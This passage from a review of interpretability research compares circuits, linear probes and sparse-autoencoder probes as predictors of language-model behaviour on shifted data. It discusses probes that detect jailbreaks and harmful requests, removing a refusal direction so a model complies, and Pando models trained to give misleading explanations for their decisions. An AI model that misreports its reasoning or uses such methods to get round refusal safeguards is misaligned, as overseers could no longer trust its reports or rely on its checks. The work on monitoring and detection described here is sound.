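The results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that features with a causal role were the most robust predictors of a language model's errors. In their study, many locations in the network predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but very few still did after a distribution shift. Those few were the locations that had a causal effect on the answer.

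The two studies predict different things, and they expose their measurements to different kinds of change:

| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they predict | Which rule a model follows | Whether a given answer is correct |
| What they compare | Many models | Many prompts given to one model |
| Inputs on which they read the internals | Familiar | The unfamiliar prompt itself |
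| What they need | Other models whose rule is known | A known algorithm and its location in the model |
| What could break the forecast | Models that developed differently | A prompt that changes what the features indicate |

Huang and colleagues read the model's state while it processes an unfamiliar prompt. If a feature only happened to accompany correct answers on familiar prompts, an unfamiliar detail such as a lira sign or a Chinese name can change the feature without changing the answer, or change the answer without changing the feature. This is less likely if the feature helps produce the answer.

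Li and colleagues measure attention on familiar strings, so the unfamiliar strings can't affect the measurement. They need only a trait that tends to accompany the nesting rule across models, which can be a by-product of learning the rule. Both findings can therefore be right. A causal role helps when a prediction about one model has to hold as its inputs change, but it isn't needed to tell models apart. It also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, since some of Huang and colleagues' strongly causal features predicted errors poorly.

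*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on the same arithmetic problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model was right 87.4% of the time with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, the researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for its answer to a problem such as 44 + 22 over its answer to 44 − 22. They treated the top 1% of units as the circuit for that format.

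Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were better at sums in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result is not statistically significant with so few models. The digit circuit's contribution also helped to predict whether individual answers were right. Answers to sums in words were almost always wrong when the circuit contributed little, and more likely to be right, but not certain to be, when it contributed a lot.

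As with the bracket models, information from outside the network was hard to improve on. In a detailed test on Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared the circuit with the model's uncertainty about its next token. The circuit accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English and 5.3% in Spanish, while uncertainty accounted for 11.9% and 20.4%. The circuit added some information that uncertainty lacked, and it matched or outperformed probes trained on thousands of labelled examples. But measuring either quantity requires running the model on the sum in words, so neither predicts correctness in advance.

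Circuits can also rank image models by how accurate they are on a new style of picture. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extract a circuit for each category, such as "dog", in different styles. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same category minus the average similarity between circuits for different categories. Across 48 models, its rank correlation with accuracy on a style left out of training was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare activations. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the score ranks models correctly given enough styles, but the proof assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, which they could check only by experiment. The 48 models differ in architecture, training objective and regularisation, so a forecast from those settings would be a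 natural baseline, since a similar forecast worked well for the bracket models.

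## Concept probes and learned feature dictionaries on shifted data

Li and colleagues ranked bracket models slightly better using general attention statistics than using heads they had interpreted. Other researchers have made a similar comparison within single language models. They build two detectors for some property of a text, such as harmful intent, one directly from the model's activations and the other from the readable features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They then test both on data unlike the data used to build them. If readable features make a detector more robust, the SAE-based detector should do better.

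### Three ways to build a detector

Representation engineering finds a direction for a concept by contrasting prompts. Zou and colleagues insert texts into a template that asks the model to consider how much of the concept each one contains, and record the activations at the last token. They then pair the recordings and subtract one from the other, which cancels much of what the two texts share. *Principal component analysis* finds the direction *v* along which these differences vary most. For a new text with activations *a*, the detector computes

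score = *v* · *a*

Between 5 and 128 unlabelled texts are usually enough to find the direction. A few labelled examples then show which end of the direction means "more" and which layer works best.

Zou and colleagues tested directions for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models chose the true answer 32% of the time on average, and 47% when asked to rate how truthful each answer was. The directions reached 57% to 61%, depending on which of three small sets of examples they came from. One set was 50 science questions, so the direction carried over to a different kind of question. But in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that on a version of GPT-4o the method did no better than asking the model whether a text had the property in question.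 They suggest that GPT-4o is better at answering such questions than Llama 2.

A *linear probe* needs labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The researcher fits weights *w* and a constant *b* to their activations so that the formula

*p*(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *a* + *b*))

gives the labelled answers as often as possible. Every entry in the list of activations can receive some weight.

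An *SAE probe* applies the same formula to only a few features from the dictionary. For each feature *i*, the researcher computes the gap between its average activation on the two classes,

*g*ᵢ = | mean of *f*ᵢ on harmful requests − mean of *f*ᵢ on harmless requests |

and keeps the *k* features with the largest gaps. The dictionary is a bottom-up tool, since training produces it before anyone has chosen a concept, but the labels decide which features the probe uses. Here are some invented averages:

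| Feature | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Question marks | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cooking | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With *k* = 2, the probe uses a weapons feature and a question-mark feature. The second helps only as long as harmless requests are questions and harmful ones aren't. A linear probe could learn the same accidental correlation, but it would combine both cues into one direction, so nobody could see them separately.

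### Harmful requests in new disguises

The Google DeepMind team discussed earlier ran its main test of SAEs on this problem. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They had expected SAE probes to perform better on unfamiliar data because a probe with only a few readable features is less likely to pick up accidental cues.

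They made the task hard in two ways. Some harmful requests came with a *jailbreak*, wording meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The shifted test changed every ingredient:

| | Training data | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Source of harmless requests | Alpaca | Internal chat data and requests that models often refuse by mistake |
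| Jailbreaks | Four, including an "AIM" role-play | Two others |
| Innocent tasks on harmful text | Count the words; ignore one instruction | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on the 3,850 shifted ones. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar requests but clearly worse on shifted ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

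Part of the problem is that the dictionary leaves out information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on activations that the SAE had rebuilt from its features. These probes scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar test requests, and 0.048 lower for shifted ones. The missing information mattered little until the inputs changed, just as the faint directions in the bracket network mattered only at greater depth.

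The comparison favoured linear probes somewhat more than it appears to. In an early version of the data, only the harmless requests included questions. The researchers noticed this because one of the best SAE features for separating the classes seemed to respond to question marks. They removed this cue and several others before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from a check that the SAE had made possible. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their original reasoning. Even a perfect dictionary would contain features for accidental cues as well as for the real property, and selecting features by gaps does not favour the real one. Harmful intent may also not reduce to a handful of simpler concepts.

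### From one property to 113

Results for one property of one model are limited evidence about a method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting ungrammatical sentences to recognising basketball players. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the five standard methods alone. SAE probes also brought no consistent gain when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

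Eight tasks had shifted test sets. Two used deliberately extreme examples of grammar and logical entailment, three changed the language of the text, and three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The linear probe described above, ordinary logistic regression, generalised better overall than a probe on SAE features.

Kantamneni and colleagues then looked for why the probes did worse on shifted data, which is easier when the features are readable. If the probes had relied on accidental cues, removing those should help. The researchers had a language model rank each probe's eight features by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. In two of the three tasks they examined, this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it.

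The bigger problem was that good features were narrower than their labels. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French text was 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French translation of the phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", accurately described the English text it was based on but was a wrong prediction of how the feature would behave on French text. The label "mentions of the English phrase" would have fit the same evidence.

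Linear probes don't always outperform sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on unfamiliar data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to recognise whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On familiar passages, linear probes were right about 90% of the time and the best single SAE features about 80%. Both also did well on equations with or without a missing variable. On questions about celebrities, where the answer depends on whether the model knows the person, the linear probe did badly and a few SAE features did considerably better. Other SAE features worked on other unfamiliar sets, but the usual search missed them because they weren't the best on the training data. Combining several features improved results on familiar passages but not on the unfamiliar sets.

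Tillman and Mossing's results for GPT-4o are in between. SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text beat ordinary probes on most of the familiar data. Tillman and Mossing then tested harassment and violence detectors on two kinds of shift: from English to other languages, and from single messages to conversations. In two of these four tests, SAE probes did worse on the shifted data than linear probes with the same score on familiar data.

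### The dictionary's own training data

An SAE has its own training distribution, separate from the model's and the probe's. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, one on web text and the other on chat conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens.

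The researchers tested whether either dictionary could express the model's *refusal direction*, defined as the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Removing this direction makes the model refuse less. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. That chat feature responded mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Removing the feature prevented refusals slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest web-text feature responded to harmful words such as "bomb" wherever they occurred.

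Kissane and colleagues think this happens because web text often mentions harm but seldom contains a harmful instruction to an assistant, so a dictionary of limited size is unlikely to include an entry for such instructions. The training text mattered even more than the model, since an SAE trained on chat data with the model from before its chat training captured the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model. The problem would be hard to detect from the usual quality score, because the web-text SAE still accounted for 75% of the variation in activations on chat data, compared with 81% for the chat SAE. The researchers trained one SAE per dataset on one small model, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

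This makes it less likely that researchers can train one dictionary and reuse it for any question. It also suggests a remedy. When Smith and colleagues trained their SAEs further on chat data, they closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

Other evidence suggests that more suitable text won't fix everything. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

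The weakness might lie in how an SAE computes its features rather than in the idea of a dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose a network represents three concepts along different directions in a plane, and the training data contain the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. No linear probe can respond to the first concept and ignore the other two, because it would have to be perpendicular to both of their directions, which is impossible in a plane. In this toy case SAEs, which compute their features in a single step, also failed on the missing combination. *Sparse coding*, which runs a separate search on each input for the few features that best explain it, recovered all three concepts.

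### Finding concepts nobody asked for

Defenders of SAEs reply that detecting harmful intent is the wrong use for them. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, agree with Nanda that SAEs are better suited to finding new concepts than to acting on known ones, and argue that the negative results all come from tasks with known concepts.

The question-mark feature fits this description, and Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar. In their task of telling ChatGPT's writing from people's, one SAE feature had an AUC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where its score was highest, so the SAE made the discovery more convenient but was not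 necessary for it.

The best result in favour of readable features comes from using them to change what a classifier does on unfamiliar inputs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a language model with 70 million weights to build a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could separate the two groups equally well by profession or by gender. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

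Marks and colleagues identified 67 SAE features that contributed to the classifier's answers. A person read the texts that activated each feature and judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession. Many of these responded to language about women or men. The researchers set all 55 to zero and, in one version of the method, then retrained the classifier on the original, lopsided set of biographies.

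| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Without them, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

On this test, the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender half the time. After the edit and retraining, the classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, even though its own training data included no male nurses. It also predicted profession as accurately when people chose the features as when an automatic method chose 55 of them using the balanced set's gender labels. The same automatic method applied to individual neurons reached only 75.5% accuracy on profession, and the researchers gave up on judging neurons by hand because they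 couldn't interpret them.

Removing features worked well on the biographies because the unwanted cue was the main problem and the features for profession still worked on the test data. It helped Kantamneni and colleagues little because the relevant feature itself stopped responding in French, so removing other features couldn't fix the probe.

Anyone who read the 67 features could also predict, before seeing a male nurse, that the original classifier would often get male nurses wrong. Someone who had noticed only that all the nurses in the training data were women would have suspected this, but couldn't have known how heavily the classifier relied on gender. Marks and colleagues built the data around a single known cue, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would recognise an unwanted feature they weren't expecting.

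### When probes transfer

For a property that researchers can name and label, a plain linear probe currently has a better record on shifted data than a probe on SAE features. The celebrity questions are an exception, and the follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* leaves open the possibility that a future kind of SAE might do better. But linear probes can still be unreliable. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data.

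That seems hard to reconcile with Smith and colleagues' AUC of 0.999. One likely reason for the difference is that they trained on harmless requests containing harmful text, so alarming words alone couldn't separate the classes. They had also removed obvious formatting cues. The measures differ too. If a shift lowers every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but accuracy can collapse because many harmful requests may fall below the alarm threshold.

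*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts and tested classifiers on each dataset after training them on the others. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) summarises the result as a loss of 8 to 16 AUC points compared with the usual test, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Probes also struggle with very long inputs and with conversations of several turns, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár and colleagues, 2026).

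Changing the model can disrupt a probe less than changing the data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The probes remained usable, beating a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on prompts from the test set used to train them. On a second set the lead was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes therefore responded partly to how harmful a prompt sounded, which a text-only classifier could detect to some extent without access to the model.

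Probes also transfer better when the model is asked to classify the input. Tillman and Mossing added a question after the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained the probe on the activations that followed. This did at least as well as an ordinary probe in all four of their tests on shifted data. David and Fomin used a similar method on three open models, with whole datasets held out. They appended an instruction to classify the request, applied the probe there, and then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the model's reply. This improved detection in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, with average gains per model of up to about 4 AUC points.

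The probe ranked requests about as well when the models were told to sort them into "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, as when the classes were named "malicious" and "benign". Replacing the instruction with an unrelated fact about the ocean had almost no effect on Llama compared with adding nothing. On Gemma, the instruction seems to have made the directions for different sources of malicious prompts more alike. When the probe was trained on all sources but one and tested on the last, the instruction raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.93. David and Fomin claim only that the probe's readings carry over better, not that it detects harmfulness itself.

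### A detector of harm doesn't predict a refusal

If a probe keeps working on new data, some pattern in the model's activations still correlates with the property. This is evidence about the model's internals, but it isn't enough to predict what the model will do. In Smith and colleagues' data, a request counts as harmful whether the model refuses it or a jailbreak succeeds and the model helps. A perfect detector would give both requests a high score, so that score alone couldn't be used to predict which one the model would answer.

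Researchers can also show that a model uses a feature without predicting how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Kissane and colleagues removed their refusal feature to make the model comply, but they didn't use the feature's natural activation to predict which unfamiliar requests the intact model would refuse.

Some probes do target the model's own behaviour. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model mixes up which obligation belongs to whom in a text. It then froze the probes and tested them on texts with changes to the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of competing information. In all six models, the probe still detected errors better than the model's confidence did under each change. With two changes at once, this held in five of the six.

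*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether an answer is correct lost much of their accuracy when trained on one task and tested on another, especially where answers were long. Probes trained on the new task could still do well, so the activations still carried information about correctness, but the relationship between the activations and correctness had changed. Refitting a probe requires labelled answers from the new task, which a forecaster wouldn't have before the model had attempted it.

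## A controlled comparison of tools for predicting a model's decisions

Pando, the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, tests forecasts of a model's decisions, whereas probes for harmful requests detect a property of the input. The benchmark measures whether an interpretability tool improves those forecasts more than asking the model for its reasons does.

### A hidden rule and three kinds of explanation

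The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to give yes-or-no answers based on ten fields. There are three scenarios: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Five of the fields have two possible values, such as leather or cloth seats, and five are numbers, such as the price.

Each model learned its own randomly generated rule, a decision tree that tests between one and four fields. The rule never appears in the prompt, so a forecaster can't read it there. The team trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept only the models that followed their rule on more than 95% of new inputs.

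Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a rule for the policy scenario that tests three fields, and with this input:

| Field | Value | Does the rule test it? | Does the misleading explanation cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | Deployment | no | no |
| Conversation turns | 12 | no | no |
| Minutes since last request | 5 | no | no |
| User authorisation | Unauthorised | no | yes |
| User trust score | 22 | no | yes |
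| Request complexity | 85 | no | yes |
| Risk estimate | 90 | yes | no |
| Tool access | Enabled | no | no |
| Oversight | Low | yes | no |
| Logging | Off | yes | no |

The tree checks oversight, which is low, then logging, which is off, and then whether the risk estimate is above 70. It is, so the model answers "yes". What the model adds to that answer depends on how the researchers trained it:

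- *Truthful explanation:* the model gives the fields that the rule tested, here low oversight, no logging and a risk above 70.
- *No explanation:* the model learned only to answer "yes" or "no".
- *Misleading explanation:* the model gives the right answer but takes its reasons from a different tree. Here it cites an unauthorised user, a complexity above 80 and a trust score below 50.

All three misleading reasons are true of this request, so nobody could reject them by looking at it alone. They become suspicious over several requests, because the same reasons can accompany a "yes" on one and a "no" on another.

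There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, number of fields and type of explanation, which makes 720.

### Ten examples and one tool

For each model, the forecaster is given ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions and predicts the decisions on 90 others. The forecaster is a pair of OpenAI language models. GPT-5.1 reads the ten examples, along with one tool's output on those inputs, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to the other 90. Only the tool's output changes between comparisons.

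One car-buying model decided by fuel economy. The four cars it approved did 25 to 30 miles per gallon, and the six it rejected did 35 to 59. GPT-5.1 couldn't tell from these cars exactly where between 30 and 35 the threshold lay, but it proposed approving cars that did 32 or less, and this rule was right 97% of the time. Another model used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. GPT-5.1 found only the colour and the drivetrain, and its rule was right 75% of the time. Both results come from an improved version of the forecaster.

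To ask a model for its reasons, the researchers start its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue for ten tokens. The main tools that look inside are:

- *Gradient attribution.* Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let *e*ₜ be the list of numbers that represents input token *t*. The tool computes ‖∂Δ/∂*e*ₜ‖, which measures how fast Δ would change if we nudged those numbers. Adding this up over a field's tokens gives the field's importance.
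- *Relevance patching*, or RelP. This also works backwards from Δ, but with modified rules for passing credit through the network. It aims to estimate what would happen if a researcher swapped activations between runs, without doing every swap. *RelP* (2025) reports that it estimates such effects more accurately than a method based on ordinary gradients, in several models including Gemma-2-2B.
- *The logit lens.* This converts the activations at each layer into scores for words, as if the model had to answer at that layer.
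- *SAE features.* The forecaster receives the features that seem most relevant, with automatically written labels.
- *Circuit tracing.* The forecaster receives an attribution graph of the kind that Gurnee's team used to study line breaks.

### When a tool has nothing to add

Zhong and colleagues control what the models have learned to explain because of the elicitation confounder, the risk that a tool reveals only what asking the model would. As introduced earlier, their limit on how much a tool can improve the best possible forecaster's accuracy is √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)). Here *I* measures how much the tool's output adds to what the ten examples and the model's explanation reveal about a new decision. The gain can't be negative, because a forecaster can always ignore the tool.

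The upper limit follows in three steps. Let *q* be the probability of a "yes" given everything the forecaster has except the tool's output, and *q*′ the probability given that output too.

1. The best guess is right with probability ½ + |*q* − ½|, so the average gain from the tool is the average of |*q*′ − ½| − |*q* − ½|. This is at most the average of |*q*′ − *q*|.
2. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits |*q*′ − *q*| to √(½ KL), where KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones.
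3. The average of KL is the conditional mutual information *I*, and the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. This gives the bound.

Suppose the forecaster starts by giving "yes" a 70% chance, and the tool's output changes this to 95% half the time and 45% the other half. The forecaster now guesses "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second, and is right 75% of the time. The gain is 5 percentage points, well below the formula's limit of 29. If the output had instead changed the chance to 90% or 50% equally often, it would still have provided information, but accuracy would have stayed at 70% because "no" would never have been more likely than "yes".

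The bound is most useful when *I* is zero. If the model's explanation states the whole rule, the decision on any new input follows from it, and no tool can improve the best forecast. The explanations in Pando don't state the whole rule, since each covers only one path through the tree and Pando cuts it off after ten tokens.

GPT-5.1 isn't the best possible forecaster, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the measured gains. A tool could improve GPT-5.1's forecasts by highlighting a pattern already visible in the ten examples. A program that Zhong and colleagues call tree voting shows how much better a forecaster could do without any tool. It generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and lets the rest vote on each new input.

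### Which tools improved the forecasts

The table gives the percentage of new decisions that each forecaster predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
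| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but with tree voting instead of GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them gave the best forecasts, and examining their internals was unnecessary. When explanations were absent or misleading, the two gradient methods improved GPT-5.1's forecasts by roughly 3 to 5 points over using the examples alone. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing never added more than half a point, and sometimes made the forecasts worse.

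Tree voting did about as well as gradient attribution without any access to the models' internals, which makes the positive result less impressive. Relevance patching beat tree voting by about 3 points in two of the conditions, but by only 0.2 when explanations were misleading. Tree voting has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree over the ten fields, and nobody would know the form of the rule in a real model. Still, GPT-5.1 evidently missed some of the information in the examples, and part of the gradient methods' gain may have come from making up for that.

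The gain also depended on how many fields the rule tested. In models without explanations, relevance patching added more than 6 points for rules with two or three fields, but only 3.6 for rules with four. On four-field rules, every forecaster was right between 57% and 61% of the time, and only relevance patching beat a program that copied the decision from the most similar example. A tree that tests four fields has 16 possible endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them.

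Relevance patching was better at showing which fields mattered than how they combined. On four-field rules, 81% of the fields GPT-5.1 named with the tool were relevant, compared with 50% without it. GPT-5.1 still named fewer than half of the relevant fields. With only three examples, relevance patching added about 10 points. It added less as the number of examples grew, so extra examples could partly replace it.

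### Representing a field and using it

Zhong and colleagues think the other tools failed because they show how the model represents the task, not how it computes the decision. A model has to represent a car's brand to understand a sentence that mentions it, whether or not the brand affects its answer. A probe can mislead in the same way by detecting information that the model doesn't use.

One car-buying model, for example, approved used cars and rejected new ones. For a used BMW, relevance patching gave the car's condition the highest score (7.85), ahead of price (6.82), with colour last (0.91). The SAE feature labels included descriptions of condition, but also the BMW brand, car models and vehicle safety. All of these concepts fit a used BMW, and a reader could not tell from the list which one had determined the answer.

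To test this account, the researchers took the importance scores that each tool gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 car-buying models. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores came from each of three sources.

| Tool | Which field it was | The field's value | Whether the rule used the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
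| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, ranked by how distinctive they were | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gave some fields high scores in almost every model, whatever rule the model had learned. Across all ten fields, relevance patching separated the fields in a model's rule from the others with an average AUC of 0.90, and gradient attribution scored 0.85. The SAE features and the logit lens scored about 0.50, no better than guessing.

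The account fits some tools better than others. SAE features ranked by gradient, the version in the table of forecasts, reflected neither the identity of a field nor its role. The SAE scores count only features whose labels mention a field, so they would miss a relevant feature with a vague label. Circuit tracing is designed to follow the computation, but its output was so long that the researchers filtered it and cut it to about 200,000 tokens. It may have failed partly because the output was hard for GPT-5.1 to read.

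Even a good attribution method can mislead on a single input. In the model that approved or rejected cars based on fuel economy, that feature had by far the highest score for a rejected car. But for an approved car that did 30 miles per gallon, fuel economy scored 2.5 and price scored 6.5. A forecaster could see that fuel economy mattered most only by averaging the scores over the examples.

The researchers also had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours looking for a better method. It tried 78 variants, including ones based on attention weights and probes. The best variant combined relevance patching with the model's own explanation and a list of simple candidate rules. On scenarios that the agent hadn't used during development, this variant was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for relevance patching alone.

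### New inputs, but not unusual ones

Pando's models answer questions in a wording they never saw in training, which is a mild distribution shift for them. The forecaster faces no such shift, because the 90 test inputs have the same wording and range of values as the ten examples. Pando therefore doesn't test whether a tool helps when the test inputs are of a different kind from the examples.

The models also follow their rules almost perfectly, so a forecaster who finds the rule can predict nearly every decision. The comparison therefore doesn't test how well the tools predict a model's mistakes, which the circuit for Mary and John failed to match even though it matched the model's right answers.

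The poor results for SAE features and circuit tracing also call for caution because their dictionaries came from a version of the model that hadn't yet learned any of the rules. Zhong and colleagues didn't retrain the dictionaries because of the cost, and because they worried that training on the decision data would in effect give the forecaster extra examples. They tried to keep the models closer to the original by mixing general text into the fine-tuning, but this didn't make the other tools reliably useful.

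The successful tools had an advantage too. Every relevant fact was a labelled field with its own tokens, so adding up scores over tokens was a natural way to measure each fact's importance. A real model might base its decision on something that no particular word expresses, such as the tone of a message. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues trusted the negative results more than the positive ones.

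The result is evidence that giving a forecaster lists of features from bottom-up work doesn't improve predictions. It is much weaker evidence about analysis by hand, such as the work that led Gurnee's team to the "@@" string. Gradient attribution is closer to a top-down method, because it starts from the decision and works back to the input. But it ranks fields rather than producing an algorithm, so the forecaster still has to work out the rule from examples. Pando didn't test Distributed Alignment Search, which would need a candidate rule to look for.

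### Retraining the models

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that training a model only to show a chosen behaviour can damage it in other ways. The models examined included 80 from Pando that had learned to answer without explanations. Their general chat quality had dropped to 86% of the original model's. Another language model could tell their reasoning on maths problems from the original's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

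Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models on the same rules using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This reduced the damage, and the other language model now recognised the reasoning only 53% to 58% of the time. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. The training method may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in Pando, but this correlation doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the ten examples alone.

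They also found that some rules were simpler than intended. The outcomes at the ends of each tree are random, so both branches of a test can lead to the same answer, which makes the test irrelevant. Of the 20 two-field rules they examined, 10 could be reproduced exactly with a single field. The forecasts are also noisy. On one three-field model, five runs with relevance patching produced different rules, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. Pando's averages over 240 models per condition smooth out much of this noise, but a result for any single model is unreliable.

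*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sensitivity to training. The study used up to seven training methods to plant each of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. The models showed each habit about equally often, but how easily tools could uncover it varied widely with the method. Habits blended into a model's original training were often harder to find than those added afterwards. Pando's rules were added afterwards, and *The Model Organism Lottery* didn't test gradient attribution, so we don't know whether that tool's advantage would hold under more realistic training.

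### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models without planted rules, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

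They then gave a forecaster the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. This is closer to prediction under a shift than Pando is, because the forecast concerns a deliberately altered prompt. Some forecasters could also use one of three tools for interpreting the model's activations: SAE features, a system that describes activations in plain English, or one that answers questions about them. None of the tools improved forecasts over reading the exchange alone, for either model tested. The main forecaster was Claude Opus 4.8, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a weak forecaster is unlikely to explain it.

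The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For the system that describes activations, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This fits Zhong and colleagues' distinction between representing something and using it. But Karvonen and colleagues didn't try gradient attribution, the method that did best in Pando, so it still needs testing on natural behaviour.

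They also looked at whether models can give good information about themselves. After training on the results of such edits, models became much better at predicting how further edits would affect their own behaviour. But when two small models were trained on the same data, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Those models showed no sign of knowing anything about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn from their behaviour.

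Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which the system that describes activations had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This is evidence against a common defence of interpretability tools, which is that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of, even if they can't confirm them.

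## Predicting how fine-tuning changes behaviour elsewhere

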